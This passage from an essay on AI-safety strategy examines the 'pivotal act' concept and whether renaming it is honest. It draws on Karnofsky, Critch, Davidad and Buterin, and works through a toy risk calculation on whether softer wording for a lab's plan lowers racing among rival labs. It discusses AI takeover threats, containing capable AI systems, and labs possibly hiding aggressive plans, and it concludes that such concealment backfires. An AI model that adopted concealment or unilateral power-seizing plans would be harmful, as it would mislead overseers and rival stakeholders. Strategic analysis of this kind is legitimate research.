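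Both points are about persuasion, but the appendix makes the second conditional on specifying who the powerful stakeholders will be, for instance citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. A coalition could therefore tell the good story only if it had actually decided who gets a vote.

The roadmap aimed for an international consortium by 2029 so that the plan would "not feel like a slowdown to capabilities accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Yet Kolly and Segerie warn that the major laboratories would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and perhaps longer. The roadmap's wording could mean that the consortium would impose a pause and avoid calling it one, or that an early start would let the work finish before it delayed anyone.

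Whichever is right, Kolly and Segerie published the warning and the timetable in the same document, where any accelerationist could read both. They were concerned with presentation, but fairly candid about it. It would have been deception if Davidad had told the accelerationists that the plan required no halt.

### Whether to keep the term

In 2022 some researchers argued over whether the term "pivotal act" helped anyone think, and their reasons had little to do with how it looked to outsiders. So people who drop the term do not necessarily do it for appearances.

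*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes the dilution of the term. Its author began to hear it only in 2020, five years after the Arbital article, and thinks it spread quickly once MIRI released its 2021 conversations. Most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. Some applied it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, which would include Davidad's aim of buying time unless something useful happens in the meantime. A participant in the discussion agreed that delay can qualify if somebody pairs it with a second plan. For example, six years is enough if the second plan succeeds whenever humanity survives for six years after AGI.

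One commenter would rather abandon the term. He thought it drew an artificial line between pivotal actions and all others, and encouraged people to invent heroic ones. He also thought it replaced a messy problem with a tidy one that was harder to solve. He gave the example of nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of protection that stop a failure from spreading. He conceded that a SWAT team storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but said most of the safety of power plants comes from other measures. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years.

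A defender of the term replied that AGI is new, so the rarity of heroic rescues in the past shows little about whether this case needs one. He thought the tidy version looked harder only because its difficulties were visible, and that people concerned about AI had mostly made the opposite mistake, staying vague to avoid facing the unpleasant trade-offs in an actual plan. This resembles Yudkowsky's complaint to Critch that vague proposals sound less frightening.

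The post defended the phrase less strongly than its title suggests. It asked people who disliked the concept to stop using the word instead of watering it down. But it insisted that a plan, or a set of plans, must at some point end the acute risk period, and it argued that many proposals that sound helpful would not do so even if all of them were carried out together. The critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe state a plan was supposed to reach, and rejected only the assumption that small changes generally fail to add up. The remaining disagreement was much less about the word than about whether small changes add up.

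Diluting a term can also serve someone's reputation, in this case with the funders whom Arbital wanted to protect from inflated claims. One participant in the discussion suggested choosing names too dull for anyone to borrow, such as "gigayear benefit". "Pivotal act" is itself rather bland and would probably not alarm an outsider new to it. The examples are the frightening part, so a laboratory that wanted to look harmless would gain far more by not mentioning nanomachines than by replacing the word "pivotal".

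### Reasons people gave

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a substantive reason for not favouring the "pivotal acts" framing. In *Success without dignity* (2023), an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI takeover through luck and fairly ordinary precautions, he wrote that people often discuss the danger from other developers in terms of pivotal acts, "though that's not my preferred framing". He explained in a footnote that things could go well in other ways and he did not want to be stuck with that frame.

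He described three of those ways. Somebody might find a cheap alignment method that every developer adopts. AIs might become so good at finding and fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems. Or a clear demonstration of danger, helped by AI-assisted campaigning, might persuade governments to enforce safety standards. He added that the standards could become very aggressive if a government, coalition or other actor turned its lead in AI into "a lot of power to stop others' AI development".

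That last possibility is close to the pivotal act. Karnofsky kept it as one route among several and did not pretend to have ruled out force, so his footnote is accurate about what he changed. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that reputation matters, however unpleasant people find it to deal with, and that the cause would benefit from people with good reputations among regulators and the public. He did not connect this to his dislike of the frame, and the reason he gave for that dislike fits the rest of the essay, though a suspicious reader could conclude that he disliked the frame because it was bad publicity.

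Buterin's admission that d/acc re-brands Bostrom's strategy shows that people in this debate rename ideas to reach a new audience, but not that d/acc is a new name for the pivotal act.

Critch wrote in June 2022 that, "thankfully", no successful AGI laboratory was then oriented towards carrying out a pivotal act, at least not on its own. But he was an outsider, and by his own account of how rivals and employees would respond to such a plan, a laboratory that had one would have strong reasons to hide it. He might therefore have formed the same impression whether or not such a plan existed. Finding out whether a company had abandoned the plan or merely stopped discussing it would require evidence of what it was preparing to do, such as internal records or the testimony of former staff.

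### When rivals' fear is part of the risk

If Critch was right that fear of a rival's plan makes laboratories race, then describing the plan in gentler words can reduce the danger. Suppose that fear has raised p from 5% to 7% for all ten projects in the toy formula, with h at 50%. The yearly risk is then about 30%. If the laboratory with the feared plan gives it a gentler name and its rivals relax, p returns to 5% and the risk falls to about 22%, although the laboratory's intentions haven't changed.

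Suppose also that a leak would frighten the rivals more than ever and raise p to 9%, making the yearly risk about 37%. Over one year, the gentler name lowers the expected risk as long as the chance of a leak is below roughly one in two. This result is uncomfortable because it seems to be an argument for deception.

The calculation ignores what happens later. If a leak has a 20% chance each year, the secret has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years. After a leak, rivals have no reason to believe the laboratory's other promises, including a sincere offer to stop. Rivals can also work out beforehand that a laboratory with an aggressive plan would choose gentle words. Once they expect this, the words no longer calm them, and p does not fall.

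Rivals have better reason to relax if they can observe a difference, such as a vote on how the system works, the ability to inspect it, or a requirement that its owner halt along with everybody else. These reforms change the plan as well as improve its reputation. Giving rivals a veto, for example, is a real change even if a laboratory does it purely to look good.

Davidad's bargaining procedure offers coalition members something of this kind. But a country outside the coalition would have no vote. It would want to know what the system could do to its data centres, and the name Safeguarded AI probably wouldn't reassure it.
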